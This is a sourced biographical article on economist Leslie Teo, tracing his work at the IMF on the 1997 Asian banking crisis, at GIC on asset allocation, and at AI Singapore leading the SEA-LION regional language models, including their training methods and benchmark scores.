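# Leslie Teo's career: from economics and investment strategy to AI Singapore

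## Leslie Teo's career in outline and the sources for it

Leslie Teo is a Singaporean economist and Senior Director of AI Products at AI Singapore, the country's national AI programme. He leads SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network), a family of openly released large language models for the region, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Since February 2026 he has also been a member of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a body of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists him as a former chief economist of the sovereign wealth fund GIC and an adjunct professor at Nanyang Technological University, with seats on several boards. The Business Times' author page, *Leslie Teo*, shows that he signs newspaper columns with his AI Singapore and UN titles.

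Leslie Teo worked in economics and investment before he moved into AI. From 1996 to 2019 he was at the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) and GIC. He then moved to data science at the technology company Grab, and later worked at the insurer Great Eastern before joining AI Singapore.

AI Singapore's staff biography of Teo gives the fullest account of his career, but the only date in it is 2019. The dates for earlier years come from a biography that GIC printed for an event in 2017, when Teo was its chief economist. A 2014 text for the French economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques and a later one from Sygnum, a digital-asset bank that Teo advised while he was at Grab, help to narrow down when some of the undated steps happened. His start date at AI Singapore has to be inferred from the Tech For Good Institute's April 2024 interview, *Increasing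 Southeast Asian Representation in AI*, in which Teo said that he took the role "about a year and a half ago".

Two appointments have exact dates because the organisations had to announce them. Sofina (2023), a Belgian investment company listed on the Brussels stock exchange, reported that its shareholders had voted him onto the board on 4 May 2023. The UN panel's term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's report *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*.

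| Date | Post or step | What the institution does | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated, probably before 1996 | First degree, University of Chicago; PhD, University of Rochester | Private research universities in the United States | No year on record |
| 1996 | Economist, IMF | Lends to member countries in financial trouble and reviews their economies | GIC; Sygnum |
| Undated, probably between 1996 and 2008 | Head of the Financial Surveillance Division, MAS | Singapore's central bank and financial regulator | Inferred from GIC |
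| 2008 | Senior investment manager, GIC | Invests Singapore's foreign reserves | GIC |
| By 2014 | Chief Economist and Director of Economics and Investment Strategy, GIC | | Les Rencontres Économiques |
| Undated, probably 2017 or later | Master's in information and data science, University of California, Berkeley | Public research university in the United States | Inferred from GIC and Sygnum |
| 2019 | Head of Data Science, Policy and Data Initiatives, Grab | Runs a ride-hailing, delivery and payments app in Southeast Asia | AI Singapore |
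| Undated, between 2019 and late 2022 | Managing Director for Data and Strategic Transformation, Great Eastern | Sells life insurance, chiefly in Singapore and Malaysia | Order of posts in AI Singapore |
| About late 2022 | Senior Director of AI Products, AI Singapore | Funds and carries out AI research, builds tools and trains engineers | Tech For Good Institute |
| 4 May 2023 | Independent director, Sofina | Invests in companies and funds on behalf of its shareholders | Sofina |
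| 12 February 2026 | Member, UN scientific panel on AI | Brings together 40 experts from all five UN regions | IISD |

Most of these employers belong to the public sector. MAS and GIC are arms of the Singapore state. The government sets GIC's objectives for risk and return, and according to GIC's annual report, the Auditor-General audits the portfolio that GIC manages. The National University of Singapore hosts AI Singapore, which dates from May 2017, and the National Research Foundation funds it. Only Grab and Great Eastern are ordinary commercial firms. Teo's time at Great Eastern is the least documented post in the table, and the only source for it is a single paragraph by his next employer.

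### Education and qualifications

Teo earned his first degree at the University of Chicago and his doctorate, in economics and finance, at the University of Rochester. He later took a master's in information and data science at Berkeley. No biography of him gives a year for any of these degrees or the subject of his doctoral thesis.

GIC left out Teo's Berkeley degree in a 2017 text that listed even his MA in economics. Sygnum included the degree while he was at Grab. He most likely finished the course between those two texts, either in his last years as an investment economist or soon after he changed jobs. This inference is weak, because GIC may have used an out-of-date biography. If it is correct, he was retraining at about the time he left finance, which would make his 2019 move less abrupt than his job titles suggest.

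By 2014, five years before he left GIC, Teo also held two professional qualifications in finance. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, awards the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) charter to people who have passed three levels of exams in investment analysis, portfolio management and professional ethics, and who have several years of relevant work experience. The Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certificate is narrower, covering the measurement and control of financial risks such as market falls and borrower defaults. The Global Association of Risk Professionals grants it after a two-part exam and two years of work in the field.

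### What the biographies can establish

Nearly everything in the timeline before 2022 comes from short biographies that employers, event hosts and Sygnum, a bank Teo advised, published to introduce him. These are good evidence for his job titles, because an employer knows what posts its staff hold and a false title on a public page would be easy to catch. They are also fair evidence for the order of his posts.

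These sources are poor evidence of Teo's results. AI Singapore credits him with having "helped lay the foundation" for data science at the digital bank that Grab set up with the telecoms company Singtel, but it gives no measure of what he built or how much of it was his work. The UN profile calls SEA-LION "Southeast Asia's largest open-source LLM" without giving the measure used, and SEA-LION is a family of models of different sizes. The sources also give no reasons for his moves between jobs. The closest to an explanation for his change of field is his remark to the Tech For Good Institute that he had seen the potential of "big data, fast networks, and powerful computing".

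In that remark, Teo dated the insight to "a decade ago", which from April 2024 means about 2014, and said in the same sentence that he "pivoted towards data science and AI". AI Singapore dates the pivot to 2019. The two accounts are consistent if he became interested first and changed jobs several years later. The 2014 conference biography supports that reading, since he was still running GIC's economics department then.

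The four biographies of Teo, from 2014, 2017, his years at Grab and his time at AI Singapore, agree on his main posts. All of them list the IMF, MAS and GIC, and the job titles they give don't conflict. They differ on his education.

| Biography | Chicago | Rochester | Other degrees | CFA and FRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Les Rencontres Économiques, 2014 | BA, no subject | PhD in economics | None | Both |
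| GIC, 2017 | BA in Economics | PhD in Economics and Finance | MA in Economics | Neither |
| Sygnum, Grab years | Bachelor's in Liberal Arts and Sciences | PhD, no subject | Berkeley master's | Neither |
| AI Singapore, after about late 2022 | Degree in Liberal Arts and Sciences | PhD in Economics and Finance | Berkeley master's | Both |

The two descriptions of the Chicago degree are probably compatible, though only a university record could confirm this. Undergraduates at an American liberal arts college study a broad curriculum and choose one subject as their major, so "Economics" can name the major and "Liberal Arts and Sciences" the kind of degree. An investment fund had good reason to emphasize economics when it introduced its chief economist, and the broader label appeared only once Teo was working in data science. The MA is also uncertain. Only GIC lists it, in a sentence that doesn't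 make clear whether Rochester awarded it, though doctoral students in American economics departments often receive a master's on the way to the PhD.

The four texts that agree on Teo's main posts are not independent accounts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. GIC and Sygnum describe his start at the IMF in 1996 and his service at MAS in almost the same sentence. The 2014 text shares its description of the GIC job with an undated World Economic Forum profile, including the phrase "key long-term trends that would impact GIC's portfolio", and AI Singapore's version lightly reworks that description. Hosts usually print what a speaker's office sends them, so these texts more likely derive from two originals, both of which probably came from Teo or GIC.

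AI Singapore's biography of Teo says his task is to help businesses adopt AI. It doesn't mention Sofina, the UN or SEA-LION, the work for which he is now best known. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* records that SEA-LION came out in November 2023, so the biography may well date from his first months in the post. The UN profile, the 2024 interview and the technical report by Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), *SEA-LION*, are better evidence of his part in the language models. The technical report lists him last of 31 authors.

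### Dates on record and dates missing

The main dates in Teo's career are 1996 for the IMF, 2008 for GIC, 2019 for Grab and 2026 for the UN panel, though some are less certain than others.

The UN date is the strongest because it comes from a formal appointment. The 2008 date comes from GIC, writing about its own employee. The 1996 date comes from GIC and Sygnum, neither of which employed Teo at the time, but a dated publication supports the general period. In January 2000 the IMF published Lindgren, Baliño and colleagues (2000), *Financial Sector Crisis and Restructuring*, a study of how Asian governments dealt with failing banks after the 1997 financial crisis. Teo was one of its six authors. Only AI Singapore gives the year of the move to Grab, though Sygnum confirms the post.

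The largest gap is Teo's time at MAS, the central bank, which several biographies mention but none dates. GIC's text narrows the range, since it states that he began his career at the IMF in 1996 and joined GIC "from the International Monetary Fund" in 2008. Taken literally, this means that he either left the IMF for MAS between those years and later returned, or worked at MAS on secondment. Neither GIC nor anyone else has published which it was. The same text lists his position when he left the IMF as Deputy Division Chief and Assistant to the Director of the Asian Department, but does not date the promotion.

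The sources also give no years for his promotions inside GIC, only for his entry. He joined as a senior investment manager, headed the team for Asian and emerging-market research, and became deputy director of the department and then its director, all between 2008 and 2014. There is no published date for when he left Grab, or for when he joined or left Great Eastern. The two jobs together lasted less than four years, since he joined Grab in 2019 and AI Singapore in about late 2022. The late 2022 estimate could be off by some months, because "a year and a half" is a round figure and the interview may have taken place well before the institute published it.

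Teo's seat on Sofina's board is the best-documented part of his recent career because of company law. Sofina's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists him as an independent director since 2023 and a member of the audit committee, with a term ending at the May 2026 shareholders' meeting. Sofina (2026) announced that shareholders renewed his term for four years at that meeting, on 13 May.

### One person under several names

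Teo's name appears in more than one form in catalogues and official registers. The IMF lists him as "Leslie Teo", last of six names on the study of the Asian crisis. IDEAS, an online catalogue of economics papers, lists the same work as Teo, Enoch and colleagues (2000), *Financial Sector Crisis and Restructuring*, with "Mr. Leslie E Teo" first. A count of his publications drawn from catalogues should include this paper only once.

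The initial stands for Eng. FSMA's *Manager transaction detail* (2026), an entry in the public register of Belgium's financial regulator, lists a member of Sofina's board as "Teo Eng Sipp Leslie", with the family name first, as is usual in Chinese names. Sofina has only one director called Teo. The matching initial and the biographies link him to the IMF economist. According to the biographies, Sofina's director, the former GIC chief economist, was at the IMF in the right years, and his work there included financial sector restructuring, the subject of the 2000 study. Wei Yi Teo, who also co-wrote the SEA-LION report, is a different person.

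## Economist at the IMF, MAS and GIC

Teo joined the IMF as an economist in 1996, a year before the Asian financial crisis. Les Rencontres Économiques lists four departments in which he worked. Asia Pacific and European II were regional, and European II covered Russia and other former Soviet states. The other two worked across all member countries. Monetary and Financial Systems handled banking and central banking, and Policy Development and Review handled the design of the IMF's loans and policies.

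The staff biography on AI Singapore's *Dr Leslie Teo* page lists his subjects as financial sector restructuring, financial stability, public debt management, and monetary policy and operations. Restructuring means repairing, merging or closing banks that have failed or are about to. Public debt management concerns how a government borrows, including in which currency and for how long. Monetary operations are the transactions, such as buying and selling securities, that a central bank uses to carry out its interest-rate policy. Neither biography links the subjects to departments or years. In his last post at the IMF, he was a deputy division chief in the Asian Department, second in charge of a team of economists.

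At MAS he headed the Financial Surveillance Division. Financial surveillance means watching a whole financial system for weaknesses that could cause a crisis, whereas bank supervision checks whether a particular bank follows the rules and holds enough capital. If ten banks each lend a modest share of their money against offices in the same city, a supervisor who examines any one of them may find nothing wrong, yet a fall in office prices would hurt all ten at once. Surveillance staff look for shared exposures like this, and for fast credit growth and heavy borrowing in foreign currency.

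The IMF was expanding similar work on its member countries while Teo was there. According to its *Transcript of a Press Briefing on the Report on Financial Sector Crisis* (1999), the IMF had just begun sending teams of up to ten specialists to study only a country's financial sector, aiming to correct policies before a crisis.

### The 1997 crisis and Occasional Paper 188

The main publication from these years with Teo's name on it is Occasional Paper 188, *Financial Sector Crisis and Restructuring*, about the crisis that began in Thailand in July 1997. Large amounts of foreign money had flowed into East Asia for much of the 1990s, and banks and finance companies lent it on. Governments kept their currencies more or less fixed, so borrowers saw little reason to protect themselves against a fall in the exchange rate. The lending pushed up property and share prices, which attracted more lending.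 The baht lost 15 to 20 percent of its value when Thailand let it float on 2 July, and companies that earned baht but had borrowed dollars now owed more in baht terms. Lenders then pulled their money out of neighbouring countries too. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects and the Developing Countries 1998/1999* put the swing from inflows to outflows between 1996 and 1997 at more than $100 billion for five countries, or 11 percent of their combined GDP before the crisis. Indonesia, Korea and Thailand turned to the IMF. The official financing packages came to $36 billion for Indonesia, $58 billion for Korea and $17 billion for Thailand (IMF 1999).

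The IMF's Monetary and Exchange Affairs Department presented the paper to reporters in September 1999 and released it the following January. Three of the six authors spoke at the briefing: Carl-Johan Lindgren, who had worked on Thailand; Tomás Baliño, on Korea; and Charles Enoch, on Indonesia. Teo did not speak, and no published source identifies which parts he wrote, so the paper's conclusions cannot be attributed to him alone. No other IMF paper under the name Leslie E. Teo has been found, though catalogues have gaps and IMF economists also write many unsigned documents.

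IDEAS lists 15 works that cite the paper, from a 2001 World Bank study of bankruptcy law to a 2022 article on emergency lending.

Lindgren and colleagues compare Indonesia, Korea and Thailand, which they call the crisis countries, with Malaysia and the Philippines, whose trouble was less severe. They describe ten steps, in order, that they expect any government in a large banking crisis to take. In the first phase, the authorities try to stop the panic with central bank loans and then a guarantee. In the second, they work out how much each bank has lost, close or merge the hopeless ones and put new capital into the rest. In the last, they sell the banks and bad loans the state has acquired and withdraw the guarantee. The five countries took these steps at different times and with different tools.

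| Country | Blanket guarantee | Closures | New capital and bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thailand | June 1997 for finance companies, strengthened in October | 56 finance companies in December 1997 | Public money for banks from August 1998; banks encouraged to set up their own companies for bad loans |
| Indonesia | January 1998 | 16 banks in October 1997, 7 in April 1998, 38 in March 1999 | A state agency took over failing banks; 8 private banks got joint public and private capital in June 1999 |
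| Korea | August 1997 for banks' foreign debts, wider later | 10 merchant banks in January 1998 and 4 in April; 5 small commercial banks in June | The state took over two large banks; a state company took on bad loans |
| Malaysia | January 1998, for depositors | A programme to merge finance companies | One state agency for capital, another for bad loans |
| Philippines | None | None in the paper's chronology | None in the paper's chronology |

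### Emergency loans and guarantees

A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it cannot repay all its depositors at once. When they rush to withdraw, the central bank can lend it the cash. Thailand's central bank secretly did this for 66 finance companies between March and June 1997. Such loans create new money, which can weaken the currency further, so central banks usually try to remove that money from circulation by selling securities. Of the five countries, only Indonesia failed to do this at first. Emergency loans did not stop the runs in the three crisis countries.

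Their governments then promised to repay all depositors and most other creditors, even if their bank failed. Depositors join a run because they fear being last in the queue, and a guarantee they believe removes that fear. But the state may then face an enormous bill, and bankers and their lenders have less reason to be careful next time. Lindgren and colleagues judge that governments were right to choose guarantees over the collapse of their banking systems, provided they carried them out properly. They report that domestic deposits stabilised, in some cases after a delay.

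Foreign lenders were harder to reassure. Korea guaranteed its banks' foreign debts in August 1997, but foreign banks kept cutting their credit lines. The outflow eased only after those banks agreed in December to keep their money in place temporarily and in January to reschedule short-term debts. Malaysia imposed capital controls in September 1998. A later IMF working paper, *The Use of Blanket Guarantees in Banking Crises*, found the same pattern in a sample of 42 crises. Guarantees reduced withdrawals by depositors but had little effect on foreign liabilities, and they were expensive for governments. The larger sample makes this stronger evidence than five countries can provide, although it also comes from the IMF.

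### Closures, new capital and the bill

The paper's main cautionary example is Indonesia's first round of bank closures. On 31 October 1997 the government shut 16 banks, offered only limited insurance to depositors at other banks, and said more closures would follow. By mid-December depositors were running on banks that held half of the system's assets. Lindgren and colleagues conclude that closing banks in a widespread crisis can spread panic unless the government explains what it is doing, manages the economy firmly and guarantees the remaining deposits.

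This reading is plausible, but Indonesia is a poor test of it because so much else went wrong at the same time. The IMF's independent evaluators later attributed the exceptional severity of the Indonesian crisis largely to the combination of economic and political crises. The paper's chronology supports this, since withdrawals intensified again in May 1998, during the riots that preceded President Suharto's resignation, although the blanket guarantee had been in force for about four months.

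Banks that stayed open needed new capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. If a bank had loans worth 100 and deposits of 92, for example, its capital would be 8. If the loans then lost 10 in value, the capital would be gone and the bank would owe depositors 2 more than it had. Someone would have to put in 10, with 2 covering the shortfall and 8 restoring the original capital.

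In a crisis, nobody knows whether the loans have lost 10 or 30, because there are few buyers to set a price. The paper recommends valuing every bank's assets by the same published rules and making shareholders bear the losses first. It recommends giving public money only to banks that can survive, and on strict conditions. It also warns against a disguised bailout, in which a state company buys bad loans for more than they are worth and the old shareholders keep the difference.

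They estimate the public cost at between 15 and 45 percent of GDP in the three crisis countries and Malaysia. This gross figure counts what governments had put in, or expected to, before they recovered anything by selling banks and bad loans. Stefan Ingves, who ran the department, told reporters at the IMF briefing that the net cost could be far lower if governments handled the sales well. According to the paper, the total could also rise if more losses came to light.

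The paper recommends that governments act early, since bad banks rarely recover unaided, and deal with indebted companies alongside the banks that lent to them. Ingves explained that a bank cannot be sound while its borrowers are unable to pay. The paper also recommends that banks build up capital in good years. It calls for stronger supervision, but says this probably could not have prevented the crisis, because supervisors would probably have been unable to act in the middle of a boom.

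### The charge that the IMF used one formula

Critics of the IMF said that it prescribed the same treatment to every country. A reporter raised this at the briefing and asked whether the programmes differed from the start or only later, in the details. According to the paper, the programmes had similar broad components, but their execution varied with each country's problems, laws and government preferences. Ingves compared the approach to a toolbox, with different tools for different repairs.

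Ingves's answer is fair on the subject of banks. Thailand left most bad loans to companies owned by the banks, while Korea and Indonesia used central agencies, and Korea negotiated with its foreign creditors. But Ingves replied only about the handling of banks, and much of the argument over the IMF's role concerned interest rates and government budgets. Lindgren and colleagues mostly leave those subjects to another IMF study, so their paper cannot settle the dispute. In June 2000, when the region was recovering strongly, IMF staff conceded that, with hindsight, the advice had not been flawless.

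### GIC and the division of a portfolio

In 2008, after working as an adviser to governments, Teo joined GIC, which invests for Singapore's government. He rose from senior investment manager to chief economist, working along the way in the team for Asian and emerging markets. He already knew Asia from his last IMF post. In 2017 GIC still listed him as chief economist and director of its Economics & Investment Strategy Department.

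Teo, Darius Liu and Tham Chiew Kit explained GIC's purpose in an undated article on its website, *Managing Singapore's Financial Reserves for the Long Term*. After years of surpluses, Singapore's reserves exceeded what it needed to back its currency by the late 1970s. The government set up GIC in 1981 to preserve and increase the international purchasing power of that money. GIC therefore aims for a return above inflation over many years.

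His department worked on the fund as a whole. GIC's *Scenario Planning for Portfolio Resilience in an Uncertain World* (2021), published after he left, describes the department as researching economies and long-term themes, constructing the long-term portfolio policy and carrying out medium-term asset allocation. Asset allocation means deciding how much to hold in each broad class of investment, such as shares, bonds and property, rather than choosing individual companies or buildings.

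To see why the choice matters, suppose shares return 7 percent a year on average with a volatility of 16 percent, meaning that the return in a typical year is about 16 percentage points above or below the average. Bonds return 3 percent with a volatility of 5 percent, and the two move independently.

| Shares | Bonds | Average return | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 3.4% | 4.8% |
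| 40% | 60% | 4.6% | 7.1% |
| 60% | 40% | 5.4% | 9.8% |
| 100% | 0% | 7.0% | 16.0% |

The fund's return is the weighted average of the returns on shares and bonds. Its volatility is lower than the weighted average of theirs, because a bad year for shares is often an ordinary or good one for bonds. With 60 percent in shares, the fund's volatility is √((0.6 × 16)² + (0.4 × 5)²), or 9.8 percent. Surprisingly, as the second row shows, moving a tenth of an all-bond fund into shares, the riskier investment, raises the return and slightly lowers the risk.

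This benefit depends on how the classes move together. If shares and bonds always rose and fell in step, the 60/40 fund would have a volatility of 11.6 percent for the same return. For this reason, total portfolio construction, which the biographies list among the tasks of Teo's team, means judging each holding by what it adds to the return and risk of the whole fund. An office building may look like a good investment on its own but be a poor addition to a fund full of shares if a recession would hurt both.

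Caixin Global's *Singapore Sovereign Wealth Fund Takes Defensive Stance Amid Slowing Growth and Trade* (2019) reported that GIC had cut shares in developed markets from 23 to 19 percent of its portfolio in the year to March 2019, around the end of Teo's time there. GIC's chief executive, Lim Chow Kiat, cited high prices and tension between the United States and China. In the invented 60/40 fund, moving four points from shares to bonds would lower the average return from 5.4 to about 5.2 percent and the volatility from 9.8 to 9.2 percent. GIC holds many more kinds of asset, so its own trade-off between return and volatility was different.

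Nothing on record shows how much Teo had to do with that decision, and the fund's results do not measure his work. Caixin also reported that GIC's 20-year average annual return, after inflation, had been below 4 percent for three years running, but Teo joined about halfway through the 20 years to 2019.

The post seems to carry influence. The Economic Society of Singapore's *Singapore Economic Policy Forum 2024* (2024) describes Prakash Kannan, a later holder of the post and also a former IMF economist, as responsible for GIC's global investment outlook and asset allocation strategy. Kannan also sits on the investment management and group risk committees. Teo may have sat on the same committees, but his biographies don't mention them.

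AI Singapore includes systematic investing among his team's tasks, but the 2014 text and the World Economic Forum profile do not. Systematic investing means choosing investments by fixed rules that analysts test on past data, and it is the part of his GIC job closest to what he did next. The team may have taken up this work after 2014, or Teo may have thought it worth mentioning only once he worked with data for a living.

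## Data science and the leadership of SEA-LION

Teo stepped down as GIC's chief economist in April 2019 and was due to start at Grab in mid-August. finews.asia's *Grab Nabs Ex-GIC Chief Economist* repeated the news from the Singapore press, and a Grab spokesperson confirmed it. He was to keep advising GIC until 30 June 2020.

The same article cites his LinkedIn profile for seven years at the IMF in Washington, which leaves about five years at MAS before he joined GIC.

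At Grab, Teo was Head of Data Science, Policy and Data Initiatives and an adviser to the chief executive. According to AI Singapore, he used data to answer business and social questions and built products from the results, with congestion patterns and safer bike paths as its two examples. A ride-hailing company can study congestion because its app records where each car was and when, so analysts can compare travel times on the same road at different hours. AI Singapore doesn't explain what data went into the work on bike paths, or whether any city acted on it. A transport ministry might ask about both topics, which fits the word "policy" in his title.

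Grab had recently moved into lending and insurance when it hired him, and he later helped with data science at GXS, its digital bank with Singtel. Grab's other senior recruits from outside the technology industry included a former chief executive of the Singapore Tourism Board and a former country manager of Visa, according to finews.asia.

Teo's remark about the potential of big data explains his choice of field, but he has not said in any published interview why he chose Grab or why he moved in 2019.

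### Great Eastern

He then became Managing Director for Data and Strategic Transformation at the insurer Great Eastern. His team had to make data analysis available across the company and apply it to marketing, risk management, digital products and distribution, meaning the agents, banks and websites through which an insurer sells policies.

Great Eastern was already reorganising this work in 2020, when it started a centre for data analytics whose head reported directly to the chief executive, according to Tan's *Great Eastern doubles down on data analytics*. The centre also handled data quality and data governance, the rules on who may use which records and who must keep them accurate. Teo's team may have been this centre or worked alongside it. Either way, his job was closer to management than his work at Grab had been, and resembled his next one.

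### From advising companies to building language models

When Teo joined AI Singapore around late 2022, his team's job was to work with companies to find tasks where AI would help and build products for those tasks. A year later, the team's best-known product was a language model.

In his 2024 interview with the Tech For Good Institute, Teo said that most large language models learn mainly from Western text, so they work less well in Southeast Asian languages and reflect Western assumptions. His team therefore wanted to build open models that would represent the region's 600 million people. He also said Singapore had a strategic need for "sovereign capabilities", meaning its own engineers and scientists who know how to build such systems.

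The government funded the idea within weeks of SEA-LION's release in November 2023. A*STAR's *Singapore pioneers S$70m flagship AI initiative* (2023) announced a national programme on 4 December with three partners, which were A*STAR, a state research agency; the Infocomm Media Development Authority, which regulates and promotes the digital industry; and AI Singapore. The National Research Foundation paid for the programme, which GovInsider's *Singapore to channel US$52 million into building capacities* describes as lasting two years. The S$70 million covered the whole programme, including speech research, and not only SEA-LION. The foundation still supports the models in 2026.

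In *Singapore Budgets USD52M to Train LLM*, Mah (2023) described the plan for a model of 30 to 50 billion parameters that could handle speech as well as text. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model with more of them can generally learn more. AI Singapore later reached that size, but by adapting models that larger companies had trained.

### How the method changed

AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models from scratch on 11 languages used in Southeast Asia. It also built its own tokeniser, the program that splits text into words or pieces of words for the model to process, because the tokenisers of popular models worked best in English.

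The team then moved to continued pre-training, which means training an existing model further on new text. In a talk summarised in SCB 10X's *From Labs to Nation-Scale AI Products* (2025), Teo described the first models as a bet that regional data would make a difference, and the later method as a way to cut costs. According to the summary, continued pre-training also reduces catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old abilities as a model learns new ones. This is misleading, because a model trained from scratch has no old abilities to lose. Ng and colleagues treat forgetting as a danger that continued pre-training creates, and much of their method is meant to limit it.

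| Version | Starting model | Text for continued pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| First models, 2023 | None | None; trained from nothing |
| Version 3, described in 2025 | Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), from Meta | 200 billion tokens |
| | Gemma 2 (9 billion), from Google | 200 billion tokens |
| Version 4, out by February 2026 | Gemma 3 (27 billion), from Google | About 500 billion tokens |
| | Qwen 3 (32 billion), from Alibaba | About 100 billion tokens |
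| Version 4.8, September 2026 | Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion), from NVIDIA | 150 billion tokens |
| | Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion), from NVIDIA | 33.5 billion tokens |

For version 3, Ng and colleagues first tried different mixtures of text in small experiments of 10 billion tokens each. They settled on 55 percent Southeast Asian languages, 25 percent English and 20 percent computer code. They included English to keep the model from forgetting what it already knew. Training took about six days for the Llama model and ten for the Gemma model.

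The team then trained the models to follow instructions, using 16.8 million pairs of requests and answers, about 5 million of which other AI models had generated. The first round was mostly mathematics, code and reasoning in English, and the second added Southeast Asian languages. After a further round of training on which answers people prefer, the team merged several versions of each model. Merging combines the parameters of models with the same structure, in the hope of keeping the strengths of each.

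On SEA-HELM, AI Singapore's set of tests for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, the Llama model's average score rose from 41.48 to 61.84 and the Gemma model's from 55.33 to 69.35. Scores on a separate set of English tests also rose, from 27.88 to 30.39 for the Llama model and from 28.86 to 35.43 for the Gemma model.

*Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, July 2026) described a switch from Llama to Qwen, but version 4 also used Gemma, and two months later version 4.8 used NVIDIA's models. In the SCB 10X talk, Teo listed diversification among the investment principles he applies to AI, since nobody knows which technology will last. Building on four companies' models in two years fits that principle, though it also leaves AI Singapore dependent on what those companies choose to release.

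It also limits how open SEA-LION can be. Ng and colleagues call it open-source and released version 3 under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. But Nguyen, Qorib and Ng (2026) argue in *OPENSEAL* that SEA-LION and its regional rivals are only open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the parameters but nobody outside can inspect all the training data, which includes whatever Meta, Google or Alibaba used. They regard this as a security risk for governments, because even a small share of harmful data can affect how a model behaves. The distinction is accurate, though it favours the rival model they were presenting, which has fully open data.

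### Version 4.8

Both of NVIDIA's starting models are mixtures of experts, which contain many smaller networks and use only some of them for each token. The 30-billion-parameter model has 3 billion active at a time and the 120-billion one has 12 billion, so each does roughly a tenth of the calculation it would if it used all its parameters. All the parameters must still fit in memory, where at four bits each they take up about 15 gigabytes for the smaller model and 60 for the larger. In late 2025 Teo said the aim was models that run on ordinary laptops. The smaller model could run on a well-equipped one.

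For continued pre-training this time, AI Singapore relied less on ordinary web pages and more on questions and answers, worked reasoning, code, and pairs of sentences in English and a regional language. The translated pairs show a model directly which expressions in two languages mean the same thing. Nguyen and colleagues had tested such pairs on a small model. With the same amount of training, the model averaged 31.48 on translation and reasoning when trained on translated pairs, compared with 23.43 when trained on separate texts in each language.

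Post-training then used on-policy distillation. The student, which is the model being trained, generates an answer. The teacher, a much larger NVIDIA model with 550 billion parameters, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Suppose the student gives one word a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The penalty is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31, and it reaches zero when the two sets of probabilities match. This method corrects the mistakes the student actually makes, which is an advantage over having it copy the teacher's own answers. AI Singapore ran about 3,000 practice conversations and tasks at once and mixed in ordinary examples of good answers. At the end, it merged each student with a finished NVIDIA model.

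All this took roughly 4,500 chip-hours for the smaller model and 8,700 for the larger, on NVIDIA's H200 chips. Nguyen and colleagues put the commercial price of their own 1,440 H200 chip-hours at under US$12,000. At that rate, the final runs for version 4.8 would cost less than about $40,000 for the smaller model and $75,000 for the larger. These sums exclude staff, data, failed experiments and NVIDIA's spending on the original models, but they do show why a publicly funded team would rather adapt a model than train one of 120 billion parameters from scratch.

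### The scores and what lies behind them

SEA-HELM now covers seven languages. Native speakers help plan and build the tests, and the instructions are in the language being tested. AI Singapore adjusts the scores for guessing, so that a model answering at random gets about zero, and then averages them by skill, by language and across the region. For version 4.8, it ran every question eight times because a model's answers vary between attempts.

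| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano | SEA-LION 30B | Nemotron 3 Super | SEA-LION 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.23 | 10.61 | 4.98 | 31.35 |
| Filipino | 55.53 | 61.82 | 66.92 | 71.01 |
| Indonesian | 65.36 | 65.87 | 70.78 | 73.10 |
| Malay | 58.00 | 62.09 | 68.66 | 73.25 |
| Tamil | 22.50 | 33.14 | 21.83 | 56.35 |
| Thai | 62.90 | 62.60 | 56.61 | 68.66 |
| Vietnamese | 60.72 | 64.86 | 55.31 | 70.36 |
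| Average | 46.89 | 51.57 | 49.30 | 63.44 |

The larger model gained 14 points on average, and about three-fifths of that came from Burmese and Tamil, the two languages in which NVIDIA's model was weakest. The gain was only 2.3 points in Indonesian, which NVIDIA's model already handled well. The adapted model still did poorly in Burmese, scoring 31 out of 100.

The smaller model's gain depends on which model it is compared with. AI Singapore's summary of the release reports a rise of 5.5 points, from 46.06 to 51.57. In the detailed results, 46.06 is the score of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. Nemotron 3 Nano, the family from which the team built its own model, scored 46.89, so the rise from there is 4.7 points. Lightning is still a reasonable comparison because AI Singapore merged it in at the end. The summary also describes the gains as consistent across languages, but the Thai score was 0.3 points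 lower than Nano's, a difference that may be due to chance.

The larger model's safety score, which measures how well the model recognises harmful or culturally inappropriate material, fell from 55.19 to 49.32 in Indonesian and from 45.18 to 41.89 in Filipino, but rose from zero to 65.55 in Tamil. The smaller model became worse at following instructions in Indonesian, where its score fell from 88.11 to 80.27.

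The fall from 69.35 for the best model of 2025 to 63.44 in 2026 is not evidence of a decline, because the earlier average left out Burmese and Malay, and AI Singapore has since added harder tasks, including some in which the model must write its own answer instead of choosing one from a list. AI Singapore also produces the scores for its own models. Its public leaderboard includes other developers' models, but an independent test would be stronger evidence.

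### Costly tokens and missing Filipino text

AI Singapore names two main weaknesses in the training of version 4.8. The more serious is that the team kept NVIDIA's tokeniser, which splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser did. In these languages, the model can therefore process only about a fifth as much text at once, needs more computation for the same passage, and learns less from each token of training data.

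One drawback of building on NVIDIA's model is that AI Singapore has so far kept NVIDIA's tokeniser. In 2024 Teo had described tokenisation as being "at the heart of understanding the SEA region", and his team had made its own tokeniser for that reason. A new tokeniser would have meant changing the parts of NVIDIA's model that read and produce tokens, which AI Singapore has left for later. Performance in Tamil still improved greatly. The effect on Khmer and Lao is unknown because SEA-HELM does not test them.

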